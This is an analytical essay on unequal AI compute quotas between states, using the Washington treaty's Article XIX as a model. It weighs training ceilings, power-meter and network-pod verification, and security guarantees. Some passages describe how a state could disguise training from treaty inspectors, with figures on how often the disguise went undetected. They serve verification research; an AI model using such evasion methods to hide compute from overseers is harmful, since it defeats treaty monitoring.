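The history of Article XIX suggests five tests for such a restraint, though they are inferred from that one case. Writers on AI verification mostly take their precedents from nuclear and chemical treaties.

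1. The restraint answers the smaller party's main fear. Japan feared an American fleet with a working base near its home waters.
2. The smaller party can observe whether the larger one is complying. Article XIX had no inspectors, but a yard that can repair battleships is hard to hide.
3. Reversing it takes a long time. A dockyard took years to build, and a government had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty.
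4. It binds both sides. Japan froze its own works on Formosa and the Bonins, and Hughes had insisted on a mutual commitment.
5. It costs the giver little. Hughes did not expect Congress to pay for the bases anyway.

The first and last tests are hard to meet together, since a weapon that one side fears is usually one the other side values. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They contrast chemical weapons, which most states have renounced, with nuclear weapons, which are more terrible but too useful to give up. Article XIX avoided this problem because the two governments valued a base at Guam so differently.

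### A ceiling on each training run

The draft treaties against superintelligence would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. States negotiating unequal quotas could choose a higher ceiling, such as the largest run that the smaller holder could finish in three months. The larger holder could then train more models and run more copies of them, but it could not use its extra chips for a bigger training run. This would reassure the smaller holder more about a sudden leap in its rival's AI capabilities than about facing far more AI systems.

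How much the larger holder gives up depends on the level of the ceiling. At 10²⁴ FLOP, its companies could no longer train models on the scale of their current best. If the ceiling were several times higher than any planned run, the holder would give up almost nothing at first, but the limit might still matter later, much like a promise not to build a base that Congress had not funded.

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres. They think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting known sites, counting chips and installing cameras.

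The inspector would then have to check that the chips were not working together on a forbidden run. One method is for the operator to keep a register of every job and for inspectors to repeat a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. But repeating a job requires its code and often the model, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

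Electrical sensors reveal much less about the work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the operator's declared work, and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds. But when Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into a calibration recording of about 28 minutes, the sensor completely missed one kind of disguised training and gave the inspector no warning.

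A treaty is more likely to allow a meter where power enters the building than a sensor on every chip. During training, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and such a meter can detect this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated data. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs.

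In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. At those rates, a cheat with five units of compute would get the benefit of at most 2.6 undisguised units, less than an honest rival with three.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place, which is what a ceiling limits. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format.) With the strictest additional checks, it fell to 5.9 per cent.

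If the same 5.9 per cent margin applied at a site with 100,000 H100s, it would hide the work of 5,900 chips, which at full speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. Power meters alone therefore could not enforce a ceiling that low at such a site.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is to limit the connections between chips. Operators would divide the chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could still run a model that answers questions in text, but the pods could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. A pod of 128 H100s working alone at half speed would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

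Scher and Thiergart do not mention Article XIX, but pods may be the closest compute equivalent to the distance that protected Japan. Just as the United States had more battleships than it could easily support in the western Pacific, a larger holder with its chips in pods would have more chips than it could easily use on one model.

The limit might rule out permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as video. It would also become less effective if developers learned to train well over slow connections. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. That is more reassuring for a high ceiling than for the one in the drafts, because if a leading model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a thousandth of that is still 10²⁴ FLOP.

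### A ban on automating AI research

A smaller holder may fear most that its rival will use surplus compute to run AI researchers and widen its lead. A ban on automated research would prohibit that use of the surplus.

Some American policy proposals already consider limits on how compute is used, though for safety and not to compensate a rival. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute to other work, such as running existing models for more users. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres.

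The inspector's task would be much harder than under a training ceiling. Designing a better training method with a finished model counts as ordinary use, just like writing software for a bank. A power meter that can tell training from ordinary use couldn't tell these two tasks apart, so the inspector would have to know what the model was working on.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 mechanisms that might help, including automated code review, screening of user prompts and model outputs, and lists of approved models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to keep operators from altering the evidence afterwards. The device would store hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints, so that inspectors could later compare the traffic with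 the work the operator declared.

These methods cover only the sites that inspectors know about, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. A state could hide a cluster of that size almost anywhere. A secret project also needs rare human experts, who may reveal it, but once AI can do the research it will need only chips.

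Scher's best answer is to check the large, monitored sites for the results of secret research. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at a larger scale, so a cheater would eventually want to test them on a large cluster. Inspectors there could check each training run for undeclared methods. This would make the results of secret research harder to use, though it would not stop the research itself.

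Inspectors could also work inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that American and Chinese inspectors could verify a slowdown without new technology if they had broad physical access and could read companies' messages, code and records of chip use. That may well be true, but such access would show each government much of what the other's companies know. Lamberth and Scharre quote a general warning from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses. The larger holder has more secrets to lose, and it would also be giving up its fastest way of making progress.

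Recruiting the inspectors would also be difficult. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Limits on cyber and military systems

A state that mainly fears attack might prefer limits on offensive cyber operations or on military AI. These would be the hardest limits to check, because a government could comply during an inspection and update its software as soon as the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an autonomous weapon can look the same as an ordinary one, and they doubt that a rival could see whether a state was keeping to a limit on AI in nuclear command. The November 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should take part in military decisions would probably be as hard to check.

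Lamberth and Scharre's alternative is to limit physical features that are easy to see and slow to change, such as a weapon's size, range or payload. Governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, including those with no AI. Lamberth and Scharre base this on Cold War treaties that banned whole classes of missile, whatever warheads they carried. They do not discuss Article XIX, but it worked in a similar way, freezing fortifications and repair yards whether the owner meant to use them for attack or defence.

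Cyber weapons have no such visible features. AMC Insights notes that sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, while the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector would have to examine the training data, test the finished model and find out who was using it for what. Few governments would let a rival's inspectors into their cyber units to do this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states might limit the use of weapons data in training, but warns that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. Its methods are for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, so a small military project could escape them.

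### Limits on where clusters may stand

A ban on building large clusters in certain places would resemble Article XIX more closely than any other restraint, but it would do less for the smaller holder, because a model trained in Virginia is as dangerous as one trained in Guam. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* finds that training depends much less on location than other AI work does, so the larger holder would give up fairly little by moving its training sites.

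Location could still help with inspection. The draft treaties would already require a monitored site for any cluster above 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues. Inspectors would have to count the chips at each site, make sure none were removed, and look for undeclared sites. Large sites give off heat that infrared cameras can detect, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

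Location could also make a cluster vulnerable. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for slowing AI by agreement between the United States and China, would put large data centres in countries outside the agreement. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, close enough for the rival power to destroy. The ability to destroy a larger rival's data centres might be more useful to a smaller holder than distance, since the smaller holder could use it to stop a rival that broke the agreement. *5 Plan A Scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that destroying a data centre is easier than catching someone tampering with their own chips on the other side of the world.

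Friedman thinks the arrangement could cause the war it is meant to prevent. In a false alarm, each side would have a reason to strike or seize the other's data centres before losing its own. Article XIX was safer in this respect because Japan did not have to attack anything to benefit from an empty harbour at Guam. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than countries with interests of their own.

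The table rates Article XIX and the four restraints against the five tests. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and do not come from any of the sources.

| | Answers the main fear | Observable | Slow to reverse | Binds both sides | Cheap for the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article XIX | Yes | Yes, for dockyards | Yes, years | Yes | Yes, in peacetime |
| Ceiling on training runs | Partly | Fairly well, with access to sites | Only if wiring enforces it | Yes | If set above current plans |
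| Ban on automated AI research | Yes | Poorly, without access to code and prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on cyber and military systems | Yes, if the fear is attack | Poorly, except for visible hardware | No, for software | Yes | No |
| Limits on location | Only if the sites are vulnerable | Well, for large sites | Fairly | Yes | Fairly |

### Chips can change jobs overnight

Compute differs most from a dockyard in how quickly its owner can put it to a new use. An owner can use chips to answer customers' questions one day and start training a model on them the next. With 100,000 H100s working at half speed, a larger holder could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the drafts' ceiling, in a little over three weeks. Even if a sensor detected the switch within three seconds, the smaller holder would have only those three weeks to respond.

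*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, in which both countries keep adding chips during a pause in AI development, so either could break out faster than before. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch the leader. Two years later, it would need less than six months. The agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

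These numbers describe an invented scenario, and Gan assumes how long the weaker country has to answer a leader that cheats. If that time also shrank, the agreement would fail sooner. But the model suggests an advantage in combining a restraint with a quota, because a cap on total compute would stop the growth in chips that drives Gan's result. Better training methods would still shorten the time available.

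The strongest reply to the problem of switching is to make switching require physical work. To turn pods of 128 chips back into a training cluster, an operator would have to install fast network equipment across the site in front of the inspectors' cameras. At a large site this would probably take weeks or months, which is much less time than it takes to build a dockyard but much more than it takes to start a program. Scher and Thiergart also suggest chips that can run models but are very inefficient at training them, and estimate that these would take one to four years to develop. An operator who wanted to train efficiently would then have to replace the chips.

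Limits built into the chips could be even harder to remove, but they are years away. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. A reliable counter of a chip's operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, the counter would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

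If an alarm released it from the agreement, the smaller holder could also start a large training run on its own chips the same day, whereas Japan would have needed years to build more battleships. But it would still have three units of compute against five, and permission to exceed its quota would help only if it could get more chips quickly. Hughes's first offer to Kato, which would have let Japan build ships if the United States fortified Guam, had the same flaw.

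## Could a security guarantee make up for a smaller quota?

A state that mainly feared attack might accept a smaller compute quota in return for a security guarantee from an ally with a larger one. A guarantee would do much less to persuade a rival, which would have to rely on the word of the state it feared most. A non-aligned state could ask both states with larger quotas for promises, but Ukraine's experience since 1994 suggests that such promises are weak when nobody has a duty to enforce them.

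A security guarantee can be a promise to defend another state, which commits the guarantor to act and perhaps to fight, or a promise not to attack or coerce it, which requires only restraint and gives no protection against anyone else. Japan gave up some of the first kind for a weak form of the second when the Four-Power Treaty replaced its military alliance with Britain. The treaty's parties agreed to respect each other's rights in their Pacific islands and to consult in disputes.

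| Who accepts the smaller quota | Most useful promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An ally of a larger holder | To defend it | The protector may not risk a war for it |
| A rival of a larger holder | Not to attack or coerce it | The larger holder may grow strong enough to ignore its promise |
| A non-aligned state | Not to coerce it, and to help if the other larger holder does | Neither may think the state worth a confrontation |

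### What allies accepted instead of the bomb

The best evidence on allies comes from nuclear weapons, because several states that could probably have built them have relied on American protection instead. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees "significantly reduce" recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons. American policymakers already believed this, though newer research had questioned it. In statistical work, however, "significantly" usually means that a pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, so the effect may still be modest.

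American support for South Korea wavered during those years, and in 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the same decade, then dropped it under heavy American pressure. The case suggests that a guarantee can make an ally feel safe enough to do without a weapon, but that it also gives the protector something to threaten to take away. An ally that accepted a smaller compute quota because it feared losing the guarantee would be giving in to pressure.

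The reliability of the promise matters too. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue that only very powerful states, and weak states without "ironclad security guarantees", have decided that the bomb is essential to their security. They add that a state is willing to build the bomb when it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers. Their argument is encouraging for a compute agreement with a small ally, but not for one with China, which is a very powerful state.

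Protectors can also try to make a promise more convincing by stationing weapons on an ally's territory. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) found that such deployments did little to prevent armed conflict compared with an alliance with a nuclear power. If the same holds for AI, a firm alliance would protect a small state better than hosting a few of its protector's military AI systems.

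These studies cannot easily separate the effect of a guarantee from the reasons for giving it. Guarantees will look more effective than they are if great powers mostly protect states that had little interest in the bomb, and less effective if they mostly protect states that seem about to build one. Phillips argues in the dissertation *Securing guarantees* that the pursuit of nuclear weapons and the credibility of guarantees affect each other. A state might therefore get a firmer promise by moving closer to the bomb. An ally expecting talks on compute would have a similar reason to buy as many chips as it could beforehand.

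The comparison with nuclear weapons has a more basic limit, because compute has civilian uses and a bomb has almost none. A protector that deters nuclear attacks replaces most of what its ally gave up, but a guarantee does nothing for a company that cannot get enough chips. In the earlier 5:5:3 example, a larger holder had 38.5 units of compute and the smaller one had 23.1. If the smaller holder would have used two units for its own defence, a perfect guarantee would free those two for other work, but the smaller holder would still have 15.4 fewer units than its protector.

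Many allies already have a defence treaty, and they would be unlikely to accept a smaller quota in return for the same promise. The larger holder would have to add something, such as a commitment to respond to AI-assisted cyberattacks that fell short of war. In its AI Diffusion rule of 2025, the United States set no limit for 18 close allies and partners rather than attempt such an exchange.

### What Ukraine received in 1994

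When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited around 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest stock in the world, according to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022). Moscow kept control over launching them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and on 5 December 1994 it signed a memorandum in Budapest with Russia, Britain and the United States. *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn, 2018) describes the three powers' commitments as given in exchange for dismantling the arsenal, which makes them a form of compensation, like Article XIX.

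The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) has only six short paragraphs. Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from threatening or using force against it;
- refrain from economic coercion intended to make it serve their interests;
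- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered, or faced a threat of, aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against it, except in response to an attack it made together with a nuclear power.

All four countries also agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

The six paragraphs of the Budapest Memorandum do not oblige any signatory to send troops or weapons to defend Ukraine, whichever language version is used. That matters more than the wording of the title, which has fed a long argument about what Ukraine was entitled to expect. The English title refers to "assurances", a weaker word than "guarantees", but the Russian and Ukrainian titles use the ordinary words for guarantees, and all three texts are equally valid.

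In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and sent forces into eastern Ukraine. That October, nearly twenty years after the signing, Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations, but registration added no new duties. Russia invaded the rest of the country in February 2022 with conventional weapons, so the commitment to go to the Security Council arguably never applied, and Russia could have vetoed any action there. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine large quantities of arms but no troops to fight. The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) called the bargain a decision that "still haunts Kyiv today".

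The promise not to attack Ukraine failed because Russia, the state Ukraine most needed to restrain, broke it. The Four-Power Treaty had the same weakness, since it would have entitled Japan only to a conference if the United States had attacked Formosa.

Nobody can know whether Ukraine would have been safer keeping warheads it could not launch. But the exchange was badly balanced. The last warheads had gone to Russia by mid-1996 and Ukraine could not get them back, while Russia could break its promise in a day. Japan's bargain was better in this respect because neither side could quickly take back what it had given up.

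The R Street Institute warns against agreements that a party can break in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it developed biological weapons on a huge scale after signing the 1972 ban. A promise not to attack avoids this problem because everyone would see an invasion, but by then the promise would already have failed.

Economic coercion is harder to identify. A larger holder that refused a non-aligned state a licence for chips during a trade dispute could say it was protecting its own security. A compute agreement would need to define coercion much more closely than the memorandum did, perhaps by listing supplies that neither larger holder may cut off. It could also set the consequences in advance. For example, if one larger holder coerced the smaller state, the other might have to supply that state with chips, and the state could exceed its quota until the coercion stopped. This would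 not defend the smaller state's borders, but both larger holders would have something specific to lose, and the one that kept to the agreement would know what it had to do.

### The problem of a promise from a growing power

A rival's promise raises a further difficulty, because the rival may be much stronger by the time it has to keep it. Fearon explained this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) by imagining a rising state and a declining one that know each other's strength and aims perfectly. Both would prefer to divide whatever they disagree about peacefully, because a war would destroy some of it. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand better terms, and no higher authority can make it keep to the old ones. The declining state can predict this, so it may fight while its chances are still good.

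In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large the change must be. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The state with more compute would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today, but AI will soon raise that to 70 per cent.

1. If the smaller holder fights now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80, which is worth 48 to it.
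2. If it waits, the larger holder will have a 70 per cent chance of winning 80. That is worth 56, so the larger holder will accept nothing less in peace.
3. The smaller holder would then keep 44, which is less than the 48 it could expect from fighting now.

Both states would be better off with a permanent division of 50 each. The larger holder could sincerely offer that today, but it could not bind itself to accept 50 later, when it could get 56.

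In general, the declining state prefers to fight if *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *D* is the change in the chance of victory and *d* is the share that war destroys. This assumes that both states care far more about the long run than about the short time before the change. The table applies the rule to several cases.

| Larger holder's chance of winning, now and later | Share destroyed | Smaller holder's return from fighting now | Smaller holder's return from waiting | Change needed to make fighting worthwhile |
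|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, then 60% | 20% | 48 | 52 | More than 25 points |
| 40%, then 70% | 20% | 48 | 44 | More than 25 points |
| 40%, then 70% | 50% | 30 | 65 | Not possible |
| 40%, then 70% | 5% | 57 | 33.5 | More than about 5 points |

Under this rule, no change in the balance of power would justify a war that destroyed half of everything, and a nuclear war would destroy far more. Less destructive attacks are more tempting. Sabotaging a data centre might destroy so little that even a small expected change in power could make it seem worthwhile. The last row probably exaggerates the temptation, because a war in Powell's model settles the dispute for good, while sabotage may only delay a rival.

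*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and claims that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds it. If that is right, the state with the larger quota has its own reason to reassure the state with the smaller one.

In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept more than it fears a later attack. A state with a larger quota could therefore keep a promise never to attack and still use its strength to demand trade concessions, territory or a higher rank. A promise not to coerce would address this, but coercion is much harder to define than attack.

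Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, when Germany and Austria-Hungary feared its growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In another of his examples, Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. A main reason was that the Finns feared he would use them to demand more. A smaller quota could present the same danger, because accepting it may weaken a state's position in every later negotiation.

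Governments' aims can change, though Fearon's model assumes they stay fixed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add this "type shift" to the problem of shifting power. A president who intends to keep a guarantee may have a successor who does not, and having great power may itself make a government more ambitious.

### Would a compute cap make the promise easier to believe?

A cap should help, because it limits the change in power that makes the promise hard to believe. Fearon points out that a rising state may have good reason to limit its own new strength if this prevents an attack. He gives this explanation for the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In the example above, a cap that kept the larger holder's future chance of victory at 60 per cent instead of 70 would make waiting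 the better choice for the smaller holder.

Slowing the change can also help. The larger holder could offer generous terms during the transition, and a slower transition would make those terms last longer. But a smaller holder that cared only about its final position would gain nothing from the delay unless it could use the time to catch up.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss which limits would be most effective. A ceiling on training runs would still let a state with more chips use them for automated AI research, where each improvement speeds up the next. A cap on each state's total data-centre compute would also limit some of this feedback.

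A 5:5:3 quota would help the smaller holder if its rival's lead in compute would otherwise have grown beyond five to three, though the rival's AI could still pull further ahead in capability while the ratio of chips stayed the same. The larger holder's security guarantee would be most credible if the agreement also limited how it used its extra compute, but much of the reassurance would then come from those limits rather than the guarantee.

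The length of notice for leaving an agreement also matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months, because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Four months is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 treaties in a study he cites, and much shorter than the Washington treaty's two years. Such short notice would let a smaller holder leave a bad agreement quickly, but it would also let a larger holder do so to escape its limits. A smaller holder with few chip factories would probably lose more from short notice than it gained.

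Finke expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they can halt one another's AI development directly. Reputation is most valuable while states still need to trade with each other, and he is unsure whether a state with advanced AI would need to trade with states that lack it. The state with the larger quota might therefore care least about its reputation just when its partners were relying most on its security guarantee. A compute cap would reduce this risk by keeping that state from outgrowing its partners.

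### Making a promise harder to break

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Most of the usual ways to make a promise convincing work badly here. A government can pledge this publicly so that breaking the promise would be embarrassing, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. It can spend a lot of money to show that it is serious, but a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would spend the money too, because it would gain even more from avoiding an early attack.

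They see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The deposit would give it a direct reason to comply, whatever voters or other governments thought. But if AI made a country vastly richer, a deposit that seemed enormous when the agreement began might later seem trivial.

The strongest option would be to make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee" and give the example of AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. *Treaty-Following AI* similarly proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would breach a chosen treaty. It does so partly because states behind in AI may expect the leader to break its promises as the gap grows.

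The state with the smaller quota would need to know that the agents refused such orders and that no agents without the restriction were being hidden. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse. AI systems capable of general research could also produce new weapons without any of them receiving an obviously forbidden order.

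Aarne and Petrie would build the limits into the chips. A secure processor on each chip would enforce a set of rules, and changing them would require digital signatures from all or most of the member states, so no member could drop the rules overnight. A country able to make its own chips could leave gradually by producing some without the processor, but the others would have time to react. Article XIX was valuable because it was slow to reverse, and this proposal comes closest to matching that, though such chips are still years away.

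Even then, the two sides would probably want different promises. Aarne and Petrie distinguish "sovereignty guarantees", which let a leading state keep advancing as long as it does not threaten others' security, from "balance of power guarantees", which stop it from getting too far ahead. They expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, and lagging states to demand balance of power guarantees while they still have some leverage. A sovereignty guarantee might rule out missile defences capable of defeating a rival's nuclear weapons. But by the time someone invented another way to defeat those weapons, the lagging state might be too far behind to renegotiate.

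Their reasoning suggests that a rival that is offered a smaller quota and a promise of good behaviour should ask for tighter limits instead. Kato Tomosaburo made a similar choice when he asked for a freeze on bases, although he was also glad to have the Four-Power Treaty.

A weaker promise could still be worth having, because a rival may be unsure how dangerous the larger holder will become. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give one state overwhelming power, a 50 per cent chance that the larger holder would gain that power first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then abuse it. The overall risk of abuse is 10 per cent. A guarantee that cut the 40 per cent to 20 would reduce the overall risk to 5 per cent. Patell and Guest also argue that a promise may prevent an attack without removing every doubt. But preventing an attack is easier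 than winning consent to a smaller quota, since a government might decide against war and still refuse to sign.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he would combine them with better intelligence, continued investment and stronger defences. He is more hopeful than Fearon's model would imply because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one country could dominate the other. If AI research speeds up as sharply as Scher and colleagues fear, his hope will be harder to justify.

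Mazarr's proposal would not compensate a state for a smaller quota, because both countries would make the same promise. The smaller holder might even give up more by making it, since the threat of sabotage could be one of its few ways to stop a rival that was pulling ahead.

### Could threats take the place of guarantees?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around that threat in their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and each would sabotage the other's project first. The methods could range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying equipment. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

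A state with a smaller quota would have less to fear from the larger holder's extra chips if it could always disable a dangerous project. The attraction is that it would not have to trust anyone. In a later article, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this argument overlooks that states could build trust deliberately.

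Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the strategy in their RAND paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr's essay repeats their main objections. They argue that the threat is hard to believe because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The two countries also wouldn't know exactly when to strike, because AI progress has no clear threshold and intelligence about it is unreliable. As they watched each other with growing suspicion, a mistake could start a war.

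The objection about targets is strongest against a campaign to destroy a whole industry. Stopping one training run for a few months might take much less, but the delay would have to be repeated, and the larger holder would improve its defences each time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but questions whether it could halt AI progress permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

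A compute agreement might make the threat somewhat more credible, because inspectors would have to know where the chips were and a breach of the quota would give a clearer reason to act. Mazarr's alternative would have the opposite effect, because he recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that nobody could destroy them in a first strike. Hardening would be compatible with a quota, but inspectors could not count hidden chips.

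Aarne and Petrie suggest a less violent form of the same power. Each group of states would be able to switch off much of the others' compute by refusing to renew a digital licence that the chips need to keep running. They do not expect states to use this veto often. It is meant to give states that are behind a way to make the leaders slow down or share technology. It would also help states that could not make a convincing threat under MAIM because they lack missiles or skilled hackers.

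Accepting the veto would be a far greater concession for the larger holder than making a promise. Hughes gave up bases that he did not expect Congress to fund, but a president who accepted the veto would let a rival switch off chips that American companies and public services use every day.

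## Could access rights make up for a smaller quota?

Access rights could make up for most of the economic loss from a smaller quota, as long as the larger holders honoured them. They would help a rival that feared those holders much less, because a supplier can usually cut off a computing service within a day. Safeguards can make a cutoff harder, but they do so by letting the smaller holder keep extra chips or better models, which loosens the cap.

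For AI, an access right could take four forms:

- reserved computing time, meaning a guaranteed share of the larger holder's chips, on which the smaller holder runs its own programs;
- use of models over the internet, often through a programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send requests to a model in the supplier's data centre;
- copies of a model's weights, which the smaller holder runs on its own chips;
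- a share of the revenue from AI, or of its results, such as designs for new drugs.

The table judges how well each would repair the losses described earlier.

| | Slower training | Less capacity to run models | Fewer experiments | Military weakness | Lower rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved computing time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | No |
| Use of models over the internet | Partly | Yes | Partly | Little | No |
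| Copies of weights | Yes, for that model | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Revenue or results | No | No | Only if it includes research | No | No |

Reserved time on a rival's machines comes closest to a larger quota, because the smaller holder can use it for anything the agreement allows. But few armies would run a secret system there. With online access to a finished model, the smaller holder needs neither a training run nor the chips to run the model, but the supplier decides which requests the model will answer.

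A copy of the weights saves the recipient only the compute for the training run. That saving can be large, and in the earlier example it equals 150 days of the smaller holder's whole quota. The recipient still needs chips to run the model.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that money is the most flexible of the four, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. One scheme they discuss, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Under a cap, however, a state that has filled its quota may not use the money to buy more chips.

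### Adding access to the 5:5:3 split

Start from the earlier quotas of 38.5, 38.5 and 23.1 units. Suppose each larger holder reserves a fraction *a* of its quota for the smaller holder and stops using it. The smaller holder's usable compute, as a share of a larger holder's, is then

(3 + 10*a*) / (5 − 5*a*).

If each larger holder lends 3.7 per cent of its quota, the smaller one has 70 per cent as much compute as each of them has left, which is the ratio Japan's navy wanted in battleships. If each lends 10 per cent, the figure is 89 per cent. The last column of the table compares what each state has left for training, research and military use, assuming, as before, that every state first uses 19.2 units to run models for its economy.

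| Lent by each larger holder | Smaller holder can use | Each larger holder has left | Smaller as a share of larger | The same, after running the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.1 | 38.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 3.7% | 25.9 | 37.0 | 70% | 38% |
| 10% | 30.8 | 34.6 | 89% | 75% |
| 13.3% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100% | 100% |

Fairly small loans therefore make a large difference, particularly to a state whose economy uses most of its quota. But that state also has the most to lose if the loans end. If both larger holders withdrew a 10 per cent loan, the ratio would return to 60 per cent, and the compute left after running the economy would fall from 11.5 units to 3.8. The smaller holder would have to stop two-thirds of its training, research and military work, or ration its businesses.

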